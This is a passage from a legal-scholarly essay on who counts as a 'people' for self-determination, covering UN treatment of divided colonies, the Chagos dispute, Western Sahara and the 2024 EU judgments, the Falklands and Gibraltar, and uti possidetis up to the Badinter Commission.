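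Even when British Togoland voted to join a neighbouring state, the UN gave no ethnic group in the territory a separate choice. The Ewe, one of its largest groups, also lived in the Gold Coast and French Togoland, and many of them wanted to live under one government. A UN mission recommended in 1955 that several areas be counted separately, but the General Assembly treated the territory as a unit. In the 1956 vote, 58 per cent chose union with the Gold Coast, which became Ghana the next year. The southern part of the territory, where most of its Ewe lived, voted for separation but became part of Ghana anyway.

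In the British Cameroons, the UN departed from its practice of counting votes across a whole territory. Britain had governed the north as part of Northern Nigeria, while the south had its own government, and in 1959 the Assembly decided to consult the two parts separately. Each part could join Nigeria or Cameroon, the former French territory next door, but could not become independent on its own. Added together, the 1961 votes were 331,230 for Cameroon and 244,037 for Nigeria, so a single count would have put the north in Cameroon against the wishes of 60 per cent of its voters. The Assembly endorsed both results in Resolution 1608, by 64 votes to 23 with 10 abstentions, and referred to "the people" of each part.

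Cameroon objected and took Britain to the International Court of Justice. In 1963 the Court declined to decide the merits because the trusteeship had ended and a judgment could have no practical effect. No court has ruled on whether the separate counts were right.

Belgium ruled the two old kingdoms of Rwanda and Burundi as a single trust territory, Ruanda-Urundi, though with separate local administrations. In 1960 the Assembly held that their best future lay in a united state. By 1962 each had an elected government that preferred separate independence, and talks under UN auspices failed to unite them. The Assembly then ended the trusteeship and recognised two states on 1 July 1962. The split did not follow ethnic lines, because both countries had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority.

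The division of the Gilbert and Ellice Islands comes closest to the ethnocultural definition. Most Gilbertese are Micronesian, while most Ellice Islanders are Polynesian and speak a different language. The Ellice Islanders feared that the more numerous Gilbertese would dominate them after independence. Only Ellice Islanders, including those working in the Gilberts, voted on separation, and 93 per cent chose it, although Britain had made clear that they would give up any share in the colony's phosphate income. The Ellice Islands became Tuvalu in 1978 and the Gilberts became Kiribati in 1979. The Banabans, whose island held the phosphate, also wanted to leave the colony, but Britain refused, and Banaba is now part of Kiribati.

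### Mayotte

In December 1974 France held a referendum on independence in the Comoros, its colony of four islands between Mozambique and Madagascar. About 95 per cent of voters said yes, but on Mayotte nearly two-thirds said no. The French parliament then required each island to approve the new constitution separately, and in response the Comorian leaders declared independence in July 1975. When the Assembly admitted the Comoros to the UN that November, it named all four islands as part of the new state.

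France held another referendum in February 1976, on Mayotte alone. Almost everyone who voted chose to stay French. Later that year the Assembly, in Resolution 31/4, condemned this vote and a further one in April, and rejected any future referendum that France might hold there. Mayotte has nevertheless remained French, and became an overseas department in 2011.

The Assembly's position is hard to defend as deference to the people of Mayotte, who repeatedly gave the same answer, and by a much larger margin than the people of Northern Cameroons. Defenders of that position have to argue that Mayotte's inhabitants were part of a larger people, which had already decided. But the Assembly did not apply this reasoning to the Ellice Islanders, who had held their referendum only a few months before the Comorian one.

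### Whether the exceptions follow a rule

Earlier administrative boundaries explain the UN's treatment of the Cameroons and Ruanda-Urundi quite well, but not its treatment of Mayotte. France took Mayotte in the 1840s, some forty years before it established protectorates over the other Comorian islands. Mayotte therefore had at least as good a claim to a separate past as the Ellice Islands, which had shared a government with the Gilberts since the 1890s.

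UN supervision fits the cases better. The UN supervised or observed the votes in Togoland, the Cameroons and the Ellice Islands, and it helped organise the elections before Ruanda-Urundi was divided, while France ran the Mayotte votes itself. But the UN would not have supervised a separate vote that it already regarded as unlawful. Supervision matters because it made an honest result more likely, but the Assembly cannot use it to decide which groups deserve a vote.

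The consent of the rest of the territory better explains which separations the UN accepted. Rwanda and Burundi both wanted to separate, and the Gilbertese leaders did not oppose the Ellice Islanders leaving. The Comorian government objected to losing Mayotte, and the Gilbertese objected to losing Banaba. This explanation is hard to apply to the Cameroons, because the territory had no common government that could consent.

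It also mattered whether the separated part remained under colonial rule. Every part of the four divided or absorbed territories ended up in an independent state, but Mayotte stayed with France. The International Court noted in 2019 that nobody had shown it a case, after Resolution 1514, in which the UN had approved detaching part of a territory to keep that part under colonial rule. Anguilla makes it hard to read this as an absolute ban on separate choices. Its voters chose by 1,813 to 5 in 1967 to break away from Saint Kitts and Nevis, and it remains under Britain and on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories. Britain had not engineered the separation, and Saint Kitts eventually accepted it.

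The Assembly seems to have had a strong presumption in favour of treating a whole territory as one people. It would set this aside when the other part of the territory agreed to a division, or at least when the division ended colonial rule in every part. The Assembly never stated this as a rule, and its willingness to divide the Cameroons without an agreed unit suggests that its practice was not fully consistent. A group could rarely overcome the presumption by showing only that it was culturally distinct and wanted to leave.

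### The Chagossians' claim

The Chagossians descend largely from enslaved Africans and from labourers whom plantation owners brought to the islands. They have their own Creole, music and food, and a shared history of expulsion. Most of those Britain removed went to Mauritius or Seychelles, and many later moved to Britain. Chagossian Voices (2026), a campaign group, argues that the Mauritian right to self-determination overshadowed the Chagossians' own indigenous rights, and that nobody consulted the whole community before the case went to the Court.

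Four specialists debated this claim in February 2026 at a hearing of the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights implications of the UK-Mauritius agreement* (2026). All of them accepted that the whole colony is the normal unit for decolonisation. Stephen Allen, a lecturer in law, said that the Chagossians are part of the Mauritian people and also a people in their own right, because of their ethnic, cultural and historical identity. He thought this entitled them to internal self-determination but not to form a state. In their case, internal self-determination means taking part in decisions about the islands and giving or refusing consent beforehand.

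Yuan Yi Zhu, who has campaigned against Britain's agreement to give up the Chagos Islands, went further. He cited the French judge Ronny Abraham, who had suggested in 2019 that a colony's boundaries could be adjusted if the inhabitants of one part freely and clearly wanted this. Zhu gave the Gilbert and Ellice Islands as a precedent. He said that nobody had asked the Chagossians in 1965 and that they should be asked now. He also argued that Chagos had never really been part of Mauritius, but the Court had found otherwise.

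Philippe Sands, who was counsel for Mauritius until 2024, defended the whole-colony rule by arguing that a different rule would let Quebec or Scotland secede without the consent of Canada or the United Kingdom. This argument is weak because neither is part of a colony awaiting independence, and a rule could allow separate votes before decolonisation but not afterwards. His better point was that the Court had treated resettlement, including the return of Mauritian nationals of Chagossian origin, as a human rights question for the General Assembly. The Court could find that Britain had wronged the Chagossians without deciding whether they were a people.

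The precedent of the Ellice Islands helps the Chagossians less than Zhu suggests. Mauritius does not consent to a separation, and a vote to remain British would keep the islands under the state that expelled their population. The same features led the Assembly to reject Mayotte's vote. However, the Chagossians could not vote in 1965, and the territorial definition gives Britain an odd advantage, because expelling the islanders removed the population that might have made a separate claim. Under Cristescu's definition, an expulsion would not have that effect.

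The Chagossians also disagree among themselves. Olivier Bancoult's Chagos Refugees Group supported Mauritius before the Court. In 2025, a House of Lords committee received several thousand responses to an online survey. By Zhu's account, it found that the community viewed Mauritius very negatively and almost unanimously wanted to be consulted. Sands noted that critics have called the survey biased. Neither the leader of one organisation nor a self-selected survey can show what the whole community would choose, which is a reason to hold a proper consultation.

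### The treaty and the claim in late 2026

Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty on 22 May 2025 that recognises Mauritian sovereignty over all the islands. Britain keeps the use of Diego Garcia for 99 years and, according to E-International Relations' *Chagos Deal Is Done* (2025), pays about £101 million a year. Mauritius may resettle people on the other islands but does not have to. Elodie Tranchez, another of the specialists, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that an annex gives Britain an effective veto over development there. The Chagossians get a £40 million trust fund but no seat on the treaty's joint commission.

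On 2 December 2025 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, a body of 18 experts, asked both governments to suspend ratification. The American Society of International Law reports that the committee was concerned that the agreement would prevent the Chagossians from returning to Diego Garcia. The committee called for their full participation in decisions about their land. Its decision is not binding, and it supports Allen's claim to participation more clearly than a claim to decide sovereignty. According to The Independent, the British Foreign Office replied that Mauritius would be able to develop resettlement on the other islands and that Britain would support heritage visits, including to Diego Garcia.

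British courts have given the claim little support. In March 2026 the High Court refused to hear a challenge to the treaty. According to Solicitors Journal's *Pompe and Mandarin v Secretary of State*, the judge held that making treaties was a matter for the government, and that the claimants were complaining about "rights never held", since Chagossians had never had a right of abode in the territory.

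On 16 February 2026, Louis Misley Mandarin and three other Chagossians landed without a permit on Ile du Coin, about 217 kilometres north of Diego Garcia, to try to establish a presence on the islands. The Rio Times' *Chagos Court Ruling Due on Islanders' Rights* (2026) reports that the territory's Supreme Court cancelled their removal notices on 31 March and declared the ban on any right of abode unlawful, though it also said that they had entered illegally. Mandarin argued that if every other people has a right to self-determination, the Chagossians must have it too. allAfrica's *L'autodétermination au coeur des débats devant la Cour d'appel* (2026) gives the usual reply, that the law of decolonisation recognises the whole population of a colonial territory, not a particular group within it.

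The territory's Court of Appeal restored the removal notices on 12 November. According to allAfrica's *Revers cinglant pour Mandarin et ses compagnons, les avis d'expulsion rétablis* (2026), it held that only courts in Britain could rule on the ban, so it did not decide whether the ban is lawful or whether the Chagossians are a people. Bancoult said the four should respect the ruling. His group is registering islanders and their descendants for a visit in the first half of 2027. Gavin Glover, the Mauritian attorney general, said the route back to the islands is through the law and through Mauritius.

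The treaty is not in force. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) reports that the legislation it needed failed to pass in the British Parliament and that the United States withdrew its support amid disputes with Britain over Greenland and the use of Diego Garcia against Iran. In September the British defence secretary acknowledged that the agreement could not proceed without American backing. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reports that on 4 November the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. Mauritius has warned that it may go to court if the delay continues.

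## Inhabitants, natives and settlers: who belongs to the people of a territory

The whole-territory rule makes a colony's inhabitants one people, but it does not determine who the inhabitants are. People leave, arrive and have children, and governments can expel residents and bring in settlers. The people of a territory could be everyone who lives there now, everyone who lived there on a chosen date, or those earlier residents and their descendants.

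Counting present residents is the simplest rule, but it rewards a government that drives out a hostile population and brings in a friendly one. Counting only those who lived there on a fixed date removes that reward, but the people then shrinks with every death and disappears within about a century. Including their descendants prevents this, but makes a child's membership depend on ancestry, which the territorial definition was supposed to ignore.

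The choice matters greatly in Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony on the Atlantic coast south of Morocco. The native Sahrawis were mostly nomads who spoke Hassania, a form of Arabic. Morocco began sending settlers in 1975, and much of the earlier population fled to Algeria. Spain took its last census there in 1974, so the table uses that year as the fixed date. The five people in the table are invented.

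| Person | Lives there now | Lived there in 1974 | Lived there in 1974, or descends from someone who did | Sahrawi by language and tribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee in Algeria, born in the territory in 1950 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her grandson, born in the camps | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moroccan settlers' daughter, born in the territory in 1980 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Man from a Saharan tribe whose family has always lived in southern Morocco | No | No | No | Yes |
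| Spanish official's daughter, born in the territory in 1970, now in Madrid | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A test of descent from earlier residents and a test of Sahrawi ethnicity have the same result for the refugees and for the settlers' daughter. The results differ for the man from southern Morocco and the woman in Madrid, so a rule based on descent from residents is not quite an ethnic rule. But apart from the Spaniards, nearly everyone who lived in the territory in 1974 was Sahrawi, so the two tests would mostly include the same people.

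### What the International Court decided in 1975

In August 1974 Spain told the UN that it would hold a referendum on the future of Western Sahara. Morocco and Mauritania objected that the land had been theirs before Spain took it. The General Assembly asked Spain to postpone the vote and put two questions to the International Court of Justice. The first was whether Western Sahara had belonged to no one when Spain began colonising it in 1884. The second was what legal ties the territory had, if it had belonged to someone, with Morocco and with "the Mauritanian entity", meaning the emirates and tribes of the region that later became Mauritania.

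In its *Advisory Opinion on Western Sahara*, the International Court of Justice found that the territory was not terra nullius (land belonging to no one) when Spain colonised it. Its tribes were nomadic, but they had a social and political organisation and chiefs who could represent them. Spain had relied on agreements with those chiefs.

Mauritania made an argument close to the ethnocultural definition. It held that the peoples of the region formed one community with a common religion, language, culture and law, that "nation" or "people" was the best word for it, and that colonial frontiers had cut through its grazing routes. The Court accepted much of this as history, and found "many ties of a racial, linguistic, religious, cultural and economic nature" between the tribes and emirates. But because they had no common institutions, even minimal ones, it refused to treat them as a single legal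 entity. It did count the nomads' rights to pastures, wells and land on both sides of the later frontier as legal ties.

Morocco claimed centuries of sovereignty over Western Sahara, but the International Court of Justice found only "legal ties of allegiance" between the Sultan of Morocco and some of the territory's tribes. Allegiance is a bond between a ruler and particular people, and it can exist without the ruler having title to the land they cross. Since neither Morocco nor Mauritania had shown territorial sovereignty, the Court concluded that no historical tie prevented the territory's peoples from deciding its future through the "free and genuine expression" of their will.

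Dillard (1975), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Dillard*, doubted that the evidence proved even the ties of allegiance, but he thought this hardly mattered. It is "for the people to determine the destiny of the territory", he wrote, and not the other way round. Old ties might influence how the UN organised a consultation, but could affect the choices open to the people only tangentially. He also held that a free choice satisfies the right to self-determination, whatever the result.

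Dillard's sentence is a good answer to a king who claims territory on the basis of old documents, but it does not resolve Jennings's objection that someone still has to decide who the people are. The Court's opinion did not resolve it either, since it used "population" and "people" interchangeably, as the Assembly's resolutions had done.

A UN mission that visited Western Sahara in 1975 found it "extremely difficult to determine" who was a Saharan native to the territory, according to a report quoted in Franck (1976), *The Stealing of the Sahara*. The difference between inhabitants and natives had seemed small, because the territory had about 75,000 inhabitants and no Moroccan settlers yet. But most Saharans belonged to tribes that extended into Morocco, Mauritania and Algeria, and many had moved to those countries because of drought or as political exiles. The mission wanted a UN commission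 of experts to decide who belonged.

### The march and the missing referendum

King Hassan II of Morocco announced on the day of the opinion that the world had recognised his claim, and called for a march into the territory. Hilpold (2025), in *Furthering the Right to Self-Determination by EU Courts*, puts the number of Moroccans eventually involved at over 350,000. The UN Security Council deplored the march and told Morocco to withdraw the marchers. Spain left in February 1976. Morocco and Mauritania divided the territory and fought the Front Polisario, the Sahrawi independence movement, until Mauritania gave up its claim in 1979. Morocco now controls about 80 per cent of the land, behind a fortified sand wall.

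In December 1975 the General Assembly had called for a consultation of "all the Saharan population originating in the territory". The phrase excludes the marchers and also seems to exclude Saharans from elsewhere. Hilpold sees the settlement as a plan to make any later referendum meaningless by having the newcomers outvote the people it was meant for.

A 1988 ceasefire plan for Western Sahara included a referendum, and in 1991 the Security Council set up a mission to help hold it, but the vote has not taken place. Pelliconi and Odermatt (2024), in *Benefit v Consent*, describe the disagreement between Morocco and Polisario over who may vote as one of the biggest obstacles to the referendum. The UN began with the Spanish census and added relatives and members of the territory's tribes whom the census had missed. Morocco stood to gain from a broad definition of tribal membership, because many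 members of the same tribes lived in Morocco. Polisario, whose cause is the survival of a distinct Sahrawi people, preferred to stay close to the census of residents.

### "Population" and "people" in the judgments of 2024

The distinction mattered in a dispute over the European Union's 2019 agreements with Morocco on fishing and farm trade, which expressly covered Western Sahara. The Court of Justice of the European Union had held in 2016 that the territory is separate from Morocco. Its people were therefore a third party to any such treaty, and the treaty needed their consent. To meet this condition, the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service consulted political and economic groups in Western Sahara and Morocco, and these groups favoured the agreements. Polisario refused to take part and challenged the agreements in court.

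On 4 October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU had consulted the population of Western Sahara, rather than its people, about a fisheries agreement with Morocco. The *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) defines the "population" of a territory as its inhabitants and the "people" as the political unit that alone holds the right to self-determination. Most of the current population of Western Sahara is not part of that people.

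The judges relied on two estimates. Polisario's representative told them, without dispute, that there are about 500,000 Sahrawis, half of them in refugee camps in Algeria, a quarter under Moroccan control and a quarter elsewhere. The Commission estimated that only 25 per cent of the territory's inhabitants are of Sahrawi origin. Together, these figures imply about 500,000 inhabitants, of whom 125,000 are Sahrawi. In a vote of all residents, the Sahrawis would be outnumbered three to one, and the 375,000 who live outside Moroccan control could not vote. The figures are rough, but even large errors would not change the point about the consultation.

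The Court did not explain how to tell who belongs to the people. Because most inhabitants are not "of Sahrawi origin", it concluded that most do not belong, which makes origin the test. Pelliconi and Odermatt also read the judgment as limiting the right to descendants of the territory's indigenous people, whom they describe as an ethnic group.

The ruling still uses a version of the territorial definition, but one that takes ancestry into account. The Court spoke of the people "of Western Sahara", and nothing in its reasoning gives a vote to a Hassania speaker from Mauritania whose family never lived in the territory. The colonial boundary determines who the original members were, and their descendants inherit membership. The Court did not have to decide hard cases, such as a child with one Sahrawi and one Moroccan parent.

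The settlers also have a claim because, as Hilpold points out, many did not know they were part of a discriminatory plan, and their children are innocent of it. The Court gave some weight to their interests, since Article 73 of the UN Charter protects the well-being of a territory's inhabitants, and a treaty may benefit the settlers as well as the Sahrawis. But the settlers' consent cannot replace that of the Sahrawi people.

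### Presumed consent

The EU's lower court, the General Court, had held in 2021 that the people of Western Sahara must consent expressly. The higher court disagreed. It held that international law prescribes no particular form for the consent of a third party, and that a court may presume the consent of a people such as the Sahrawis if a treaty meets two conditions:

1. The treaty creates no legal obligation for the people.
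2. The people itself, and not merely the population, receives a "specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit" in proportion to the use of the territory's resources. The treaty must also guarantee sustainable use and provide for regular checks that the benefit arrives.

Polisario's objection alone cannot defeat the presumption. Legitimate representatives of the people can overturn it by showing that the benefits or the checks fall short. The judges found that the 2019 agreements imposed no obligation on the Sahrawis but plainly gave them no benefit. The EU paid the Moroccan authorities, and nothing reserved a share for the Sahrawi people. The Court therefore upheld the annulment of the EU's decisions to conclude both agreements. The fisheries decision had already expired. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Western Sahara* (2024), the judges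 kept the farm-trade decision in effect for another 12 months to avoid serious harm to the EU's foreign relations.

Most of the criticism concerns the idea that benefit can show consent. Pelliconi and Odermatt argue that a people may prefer to leave its fish and phosphate alone, or to refuse any treaty that strengthens an occupation, however well it pays. They find it perverse to presume consent when the movement the UN treats as the people's representative has refused it for years. Cucca (2025), in *The Court of Justice of the European Union and the Western Sahara*, argues that the ruling replaces the will of the Sahrawis with that of Morocco and ignores the EU's duty not to recognise a foreign occupation. Odermatt, in Verfassungsblog's *Whose Consent?* (2024), adds that the Court based its conditions on customary law but cited almost nothing beyond a 1932 case to show where they came from.

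Hilpold agrees that the legal basis is unclear but likes the result. Companies and governments have often paid token sums for a colony's resources, and the new conditions would expose such payments. The test is stricter than the one that the Court's legal adviser, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, had proposed. She would have treated Morocco as the administering power, able to consent on the territory's behalf, and would have asked the General Court to check whether the inhabitants benefited.

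The test is a good safeguard against plunder but a poor account of consent. In 2016 the Court had said that the people's consent was necessary whether a treaty would harm or benefit them. If benefit does not remove the need for consent, it is hard to see why it should prove that consent exists. A large and well-monitored payment shows that the Sahrawis have a reason to agree, not that they have agreed, and consent requires that they be able to refuse even a good offer. The best defence of the Court is that, without a referendum or an agreed voter list, nobody can ask all the Sahrawis, and requiring express consent would in effect hand the decision to Polisario. But these practical difficulties are a reason to admit that consent is missing and to ask what is permissible without it.

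### After the judgments

Early in 2025 the Commission asked the Court to amend the judgments, but the Court refused, so the distinction between population and people remains in EU law.

The EU then relied on presumed consent, without a vote among the Sahrawis. In October 2025, as the 12 months ran out, it agreed with Morocco on a replacement for the farm-trade arrangement and began to apply it provisionally. Goods from Western Sahara again enter the EU on the same terms as Moroccan goods. The EU says the Sahrawis benefit from spending on projects in the territory and aid for the refugee camps. Produce from the territory carries the names of the administrative regions that Morocco uses, although the Court had ruled in a third judgment of October 2024 that labels on melons and tomatoes must name Western Sahara alone.

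The Security Council moved in the same direction. Its Resolution 2797 of 31 October 2025 took Morocco's 2007 plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for negotiations. Eleven members voted for it, Russia, China and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria did not vote. The resolution still calls for a solution that provides for the self-determination of "the people of Western Sahara", but it does not define them. Morocco's plan would put autonomy to a referendum of "the populations concerned". If that means the residents, the settlers would decide the vote. Even if it means the Sahrawis, the old argument over the voter list would resume.

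### The Falkland Islands and Gibraltar

Settlers' descendants make up nearly the whole population of two British territories, the Falkland Islands and Gibraltar. Argentina denies that the Falkland Islanders are a people, and Spain denies that the Gibraltarians are. Britain removed an Argentine garrison from the Falklands in 1833, and most of today's islanders descend from people who came afterwards, mainly from Britain. In Gibraltar, most of the Spanish inhabitants left when an Anglo-Dutch force captured the town in 1704. Spain ceded it to Britain in 1713, and a mixed population from Britain, Genoa, Malta, Spain and elsewhere grew up there.

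Gibraltarians voted by 12,138 to 44 in 1967 to stay with Britain, and Falkland Islanders did so by 1,513 to 3 in 2013. Argentina and Spain reply that these votes are irrelevant, because a state cannot take land, settle its own subjects there and then invoke their preferences. Franck cites Spain's claim at the UN in 1968 that only those with "roots" in a territory, and not "settlers", have the right to self-determination. Argentina had made the same argument about the Falklands in 1964. On this view, the inhabitants have interests that a treaty should protect, such as their property, language and way of life, but no right to choose the sovereign. Argentina's constitution accordingly claims the islands and promises to respect the islanders' way of life.

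UN practice gives this position more support than the size of the votes might suggest. In 1965 the General Assembly asked Britain and Argentina to negotiate with the "interests" of the Falklands' population in mind, without mentioning self-determination for the islanders. In 1967 it declared that Gibraltar's referendum contravened an earlier resolution, and again asked for talks that would safeguard the inhabitants' interests. The International Court observed in 1975 that the Assembly had sometimes not consulted inhabitants because "a certain population did not constitute a 'people'". The Court named no examples, but the description fits both territories.

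Britain answers that the UN Charter gives the right of self-determination to all peoples and makes no exception for those with immigrant ancestors. Some Falkland families have lived on the islands since the nineteenth century, and there was no indigenous population to displace. Most Argentines also descend from European settlers. Either side can cite Article 73 of the Charter, which makes the inhabitants' "interests" paramount but also requires the administering state to take account of the peoples' political aspirations. Both territories remain on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they have no people.

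Argentina could point out that the Falkland Islanders hardly differ in culture from the British, so the islands barely meet the UN General Assembly's test for a colony. But if the islands are not a colony, the Assembly has no decolonisation to supervise, and Argentina would have to rely on an ordinary territorial claim.

Separating the islanders' interests from their wishes also means that someone else must judge those interests, and the obvious candidates are two governments that both want the islands. A nearly unanimous vote is good evidence of what the voters think is in their interest. Argentina can fairly reply that guarantees could protect most of what the islanders value under Argentine sovereignty, but it has not persuaded them.

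The argument from roots is also dangerous. Franck notes that white South Africans often claimed that most black people had arrived after the white settlers, and drew political conclusions from this claim. Applied consistently, the argument would exclude most of the population of the Americas from the peoples of their territories, including the settler majorities whose votes made Alaska and Hawaii American states.

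The Falkland Islanders nevertheless have a better claim than the Moroccan settlers in Western Sahara. Morocco moved its settlers in after the International Court had confirmed that another people, the Sahrawis, had the right to self-determination, and about 250,000 Sahrawis still live in camps across the border. No such right existed when Britain took control of the Falklands in 1833, and the rival claim today comes from a state, Argentina, rather than from a displaced community asking to return. Gibraltar's case is a little more like Western Sahara's, because many of the Spaniards who left founded the nearby town of San Roque, but that was more than three centuries ago.

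If settlers become a people once nobody with a better claim remains, an occupying state has an incentive to wait until the exiles have scattered or merged into other populations. The 2024 judgments set no date after which the descendants of Sahrawi refugees would lose their right or the descendants of Moroccan settlers would gain one.

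## Uti possidetis and the case for inherited borders

The 2024 judgments depended on who belongs to the people of Western Sahara. Nobody in those cases disputed the territory's boundaries, although France and Spain had agreed on them between 1900 and 1912. A new state normally keeps the boundaries that existed when it became independent, even where they had only separated two districts of one empire. Lawyers call this rule uti possidetis, Latin for "as you possess". The territorial definition depends on this rule, because if a people is everyone inside a boundary, moving the boundary changes who belongs to it.

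### From Roman law to Spanish America

The name *uti possidetis* comes from Roman property law. When two neighbours disputed land, a magistrate could forbid either of them to use force to disturb the other's current possession. *Drawing a Better Line* (Ratner 1996) explains that the order did not protect an occupier who had taken the land by force, by stealth or with the owner's permission. The order was temporary and kept the peace while a court decided who owned the land, but the modern rule has made it permanent.

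Spain's American colonies revived the idea when they became independent in the early nineteenth century. Each new republic took over the land of a Spanish province or other administrative unit. Honduras, for example, claimed in its 1848 constitution all the territory that had been a province of that name under Spain. Abdulqawi Yusuf, a Somali judge at the International Court of Justice, identifies two purposes of the rule in *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2013). It gave the republics a way to divide land among themselves. It also let them claim that no part of the continent was terra nullius, so that European powers could not occupy regions where no government had yet enforced its authority.

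The rule was inexact in practice. Spanish records were vague about remote areas, and governments disagreed over whether to follow the Crown's decrees or actual possession. Brazil, a former Portuguese colony, insisted on possession, since Spanish decrees had never bound Portugal. The republics also changed the old lines. An 1831 treaty between Bolivia and Peru allowed them to exchange land to get a more natural boundary, and in 1930 Guatemala and Honduras let a tribunal adjust the line of 1821 where either of them had since established interests beyond it. The rule did not keep the new states whole either. By the mid-nineteenth century, Gran Colombia had split into Venezuela, Colombia and Ecuador, and the Central American federation into five states.

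### The Cairo resolution of 1964

African nationalists at first wanted to change the colonial borders. In 1958, a conference in Accra of political movements from across the continent denounced the "artificial frontiers" that cut through ethnic groups and called for their early abolition or adjustment. But most of the leaders who then came to power governed many ethnic groups, some of which extended into neighbouring states, and a general revision of borders would have put nearly every government's territory in question.

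The Organization of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union, held its first summit in Cairo in July 1964. Its members pledged "to respect the borders existing on their achievement of national independence". Only Somalia and Morocco voted against the resolution. Somalia claimed the Ogaden region of Ethiopia and the north-east of Kenya because Somalis lived there, a claim based on the ethnocultural definition of a people. Morocco claimed land that it said its sultans had once ruled.

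The Cairo resolution, which does not mention peoples, has a similar effect to paragraph 6 of Resolution 1514 as the International Court reads it. Paragraph 6 protects a colony's territory before independence, and the Cairo resolution protects it afterwards, from other African states as well as from the former colonial power.

### Burkina Faso and Mali

The leading judgment on the rule is the International Court of Justice's *Frontier Dispute* (1986). Burkina Faso and Mali, both former colonies in French West Africa, disagreed over a band of dry land that includes the Béli river. They agreed in 1983 to submit the dispute to a five-judge chamber of the Court, but fought a short war over the area in December 1985, before the Chamber ruled. Their agreement required a settlement based on respect for the frontiers inherited from colonisation, so the Chamber did not need to decide whether uti possidetis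 bound other states. It discussed the point anyway because of the rule's "exceptional importance" for Africa.

The Chamber's reasoning has five steps:

1. Uti possidetis first appeared in Spanish America only because decolonisation happened there first. The principle is general and applies to independence "wherever it occurs".
2. Its purpose is to protect new states from "fratricidal struggles" over frontiers once the administering power has left.
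3. African leaders who promised in 1964 to respect their borders were confirming a rule that already existed.
4. At first sight, the rule "conflicts outright" with the right of peoples to self-determination.
5. The conflict is only apparent. African states needed stability to survive and develop, so they deliberately kept the colonial frontiers and interpreted self-determination in that light.

The third and fifth steps fit together badly. If the rule already bound African states, their choice did not make it binding. If their choice is what reconciles the rule with self-determination, that reconciliation cannot simply extend to places where nobody made the choice. Governments made this choice, and the Chamber did not ask whether the peoples who had to live with the frontiers agreed to them. Many of the governments in Cairo had the most to lose if those peoples were asked. The case for the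 rule therefore has to rest mainly on the argument about stability, which does not depend on anyone's consent.

The Chamber compared uti possidetis to a photograph of the territory at the moment of independence, and said that the rule "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". The history of Burkina Faso shows how much the result depends on the date of independence. France created the colony of Upper Volta in 1919, abolished it in 1932, divided it among its neighbours, and restored it in 1947 within its 1932 boundaries. If the territory had become independent in 1940, its inhabitants would have belonged, on the territorial definition, to the peoples of Niger, French Sudan and Ivory Coast. Because it became independent in 1960, after its restoration, they were one people. The Chamber divided the disputed band roughly in half, and both governments accepted the result.

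Mali had argued that respect for a frontier left room to revise it by agreement, or even through self-determination. The Chamber did not take this up. Suedi (2023), in *Self-determination in territorial disputes before the International Court of Justice*, finds the same pattern in later cases. The Court looks first for a boundary treaty, then for colonial documents, and only then at which state has governed the area. The inhabitants' wishes are not among these criteria. The Court rejected El Salvador's argument that a boundary should not place land owned by Salvadorans in Honduras. When the Court awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon in 2002, many of its Nigerian inhabitants feared losing their rights and their connection to Nigeria.

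Suedi thinks the Court could take such wishes into account without giving up its method. She also recognises that it may decide only what states ask it to, and that governments rarely raise self-determination unless it helps their case. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming the judges, since Mali and Burkina Faso had asked them where the border ran and no third party could challenge its existence.

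*Freezing colonial borders*, published in an African and Asian studies journal in August 2026, argues that the case transformed uti possidetis. The case certainly gave the rule a much wider reach. Judges and governments have quoted the words "wherever it occurs" ever since, though the court did not need them to decide where the Béli frontier ran.

### Yusuf's distinction

In his opinion in a later case, between Burkina Faso and Niger, Yusuf agreed with the result but thought that the Court had confused the African rule with uti possidetis.

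He points out that no official Organization of African Unity or African Union document on conflicts or borders mentions uti possidetis. The rule also suited Africa poorly. Spanish America had inherited the internal divisions of a single empire, but only about a quarter of African boundaries were internal in this way. Most were frontiers between empires, which treaties had already fixed.

The rules also have different functions. Under uti possidetis, a judge locates a disputed border by consulting the colonial power's laws. The Cairo resolution provides no such method. It obliges states not to attack one another's territory, and in Yusuf's phrase it puts their borders in a "holding pattern" until the parties settle their dispute peacefully or the continent unites. He argues that refusing to redraw borders along ethnic lines did not mean accepting colonial law as the source of title.

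Yusuf's reading fits the text of the resolution better than the Chamber's does. It also weakens the claim that uti possidetis is a universal rule, because African practice was the Chamber's main evidence from outside Latin America. His reading would not have changed the outcome for Mali and Burkina Faso, which had chosen inherited frontiers as the basis of their settlement. But it matters for self-determination, because two governments can promise not to fight over a border without agreeing that it is in the right place, and they remain free to consult the people who live along it.

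### Yugoslavia and the Badinter Commission

In August 1991, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, the European Community set up an arbitration commission of five constitutional court presidents, chaired by Robert Badinter of France. Its first three opinions, reprinted in Pellet (1992), *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee*, extended uti possidetis to a country that was not a colony.

The Commission first had to decide what was happening to Yugoslavia. Serbia maintained that Croatia and Slovenia were seceding from a state that still existed. The other side replied that the whole federation was falling apart and its six republics were equal successors. In Opinion 1, the Commission found that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution", because the federal bodies no longer represented the republics and could not stop the fighting. Much of the Commission's later reasoning depended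 on this finding. A state that has ceased to exist cannot rely on its territorial integrity, so the republics did not need a right to secede.

Serbia then asked whether the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia-Herzegovina, "as one of the constituent peoples of Yugoslavia", had the right to self-determination. Serbia had some justification for using this ethnocultural definition, since Yugoslav constitutions had described the Serbs as one of the country's nations wherever they lived. Opinion 2 avoids saying whether they were a people, but holds that self-determination must not change the frontiers existing at independence unless the states concerned agree. It adds that the Serbs of both republics were entitled to minority rights, and that every individual could choose to belong to an ethnic, religious or language community. The Commission suggested that the republics might therefore agree to let Serbs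 in Bosnia and Croatia hold Serbian nationality.

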